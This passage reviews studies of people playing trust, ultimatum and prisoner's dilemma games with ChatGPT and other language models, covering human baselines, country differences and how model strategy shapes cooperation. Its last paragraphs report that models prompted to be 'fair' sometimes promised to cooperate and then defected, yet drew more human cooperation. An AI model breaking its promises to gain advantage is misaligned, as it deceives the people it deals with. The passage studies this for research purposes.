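| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 48% | 45% |

People returned less in the trust game when ChatGPT, rather than a person, had decided to trust them. Dvorak and colleagues found that people expected less kindness from ChatGPT, but the part of people's behaviour that the researchers attribute to reciprocity hardly changed. When people didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they played as they did with people, although they expected others to delegate decisions to ChatGPT. Participants who could delegate without their partner knowing did so for about 41% of their decisions.

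These results make it harder to choose a human baseline. A model playing another model could reasonably be compared with people playing people or with people playing a machine, and the two differ by seven points in the prisoner's dilemma. The gap may also depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in one-round trust and prisoner's dilemma games. The American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese participants treated both alike.

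How a model plays also affects how people respond to it. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play one-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the two players could exchange messages before choosing. They told some models to help the other player, some to care only about their own payoff, and some to be fair. The fair models were meant to value both players' payoffs but put their own slightly first.

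Even when people knew they were playing with a machine, they cooperated with the fair models about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with both the selfish and the helpful models. The helpful models nearly always cooperated and kept their promises, and people rated them as more trustworthy than humans but less intelligent. The fair models occasionally promised to cooperate and then defected.

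Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated more with models that broke a few promises than with models that broke none. The models also wrote different messages, so the broken promises may not have caused the difference. The result is still surprising, because someone who repays kindness, or who merely dislikes being ahead, should cooperate most with a partner that reliably cooperates. Many participants apparently thought it acceptable to exploit such a partner when it was a machine.
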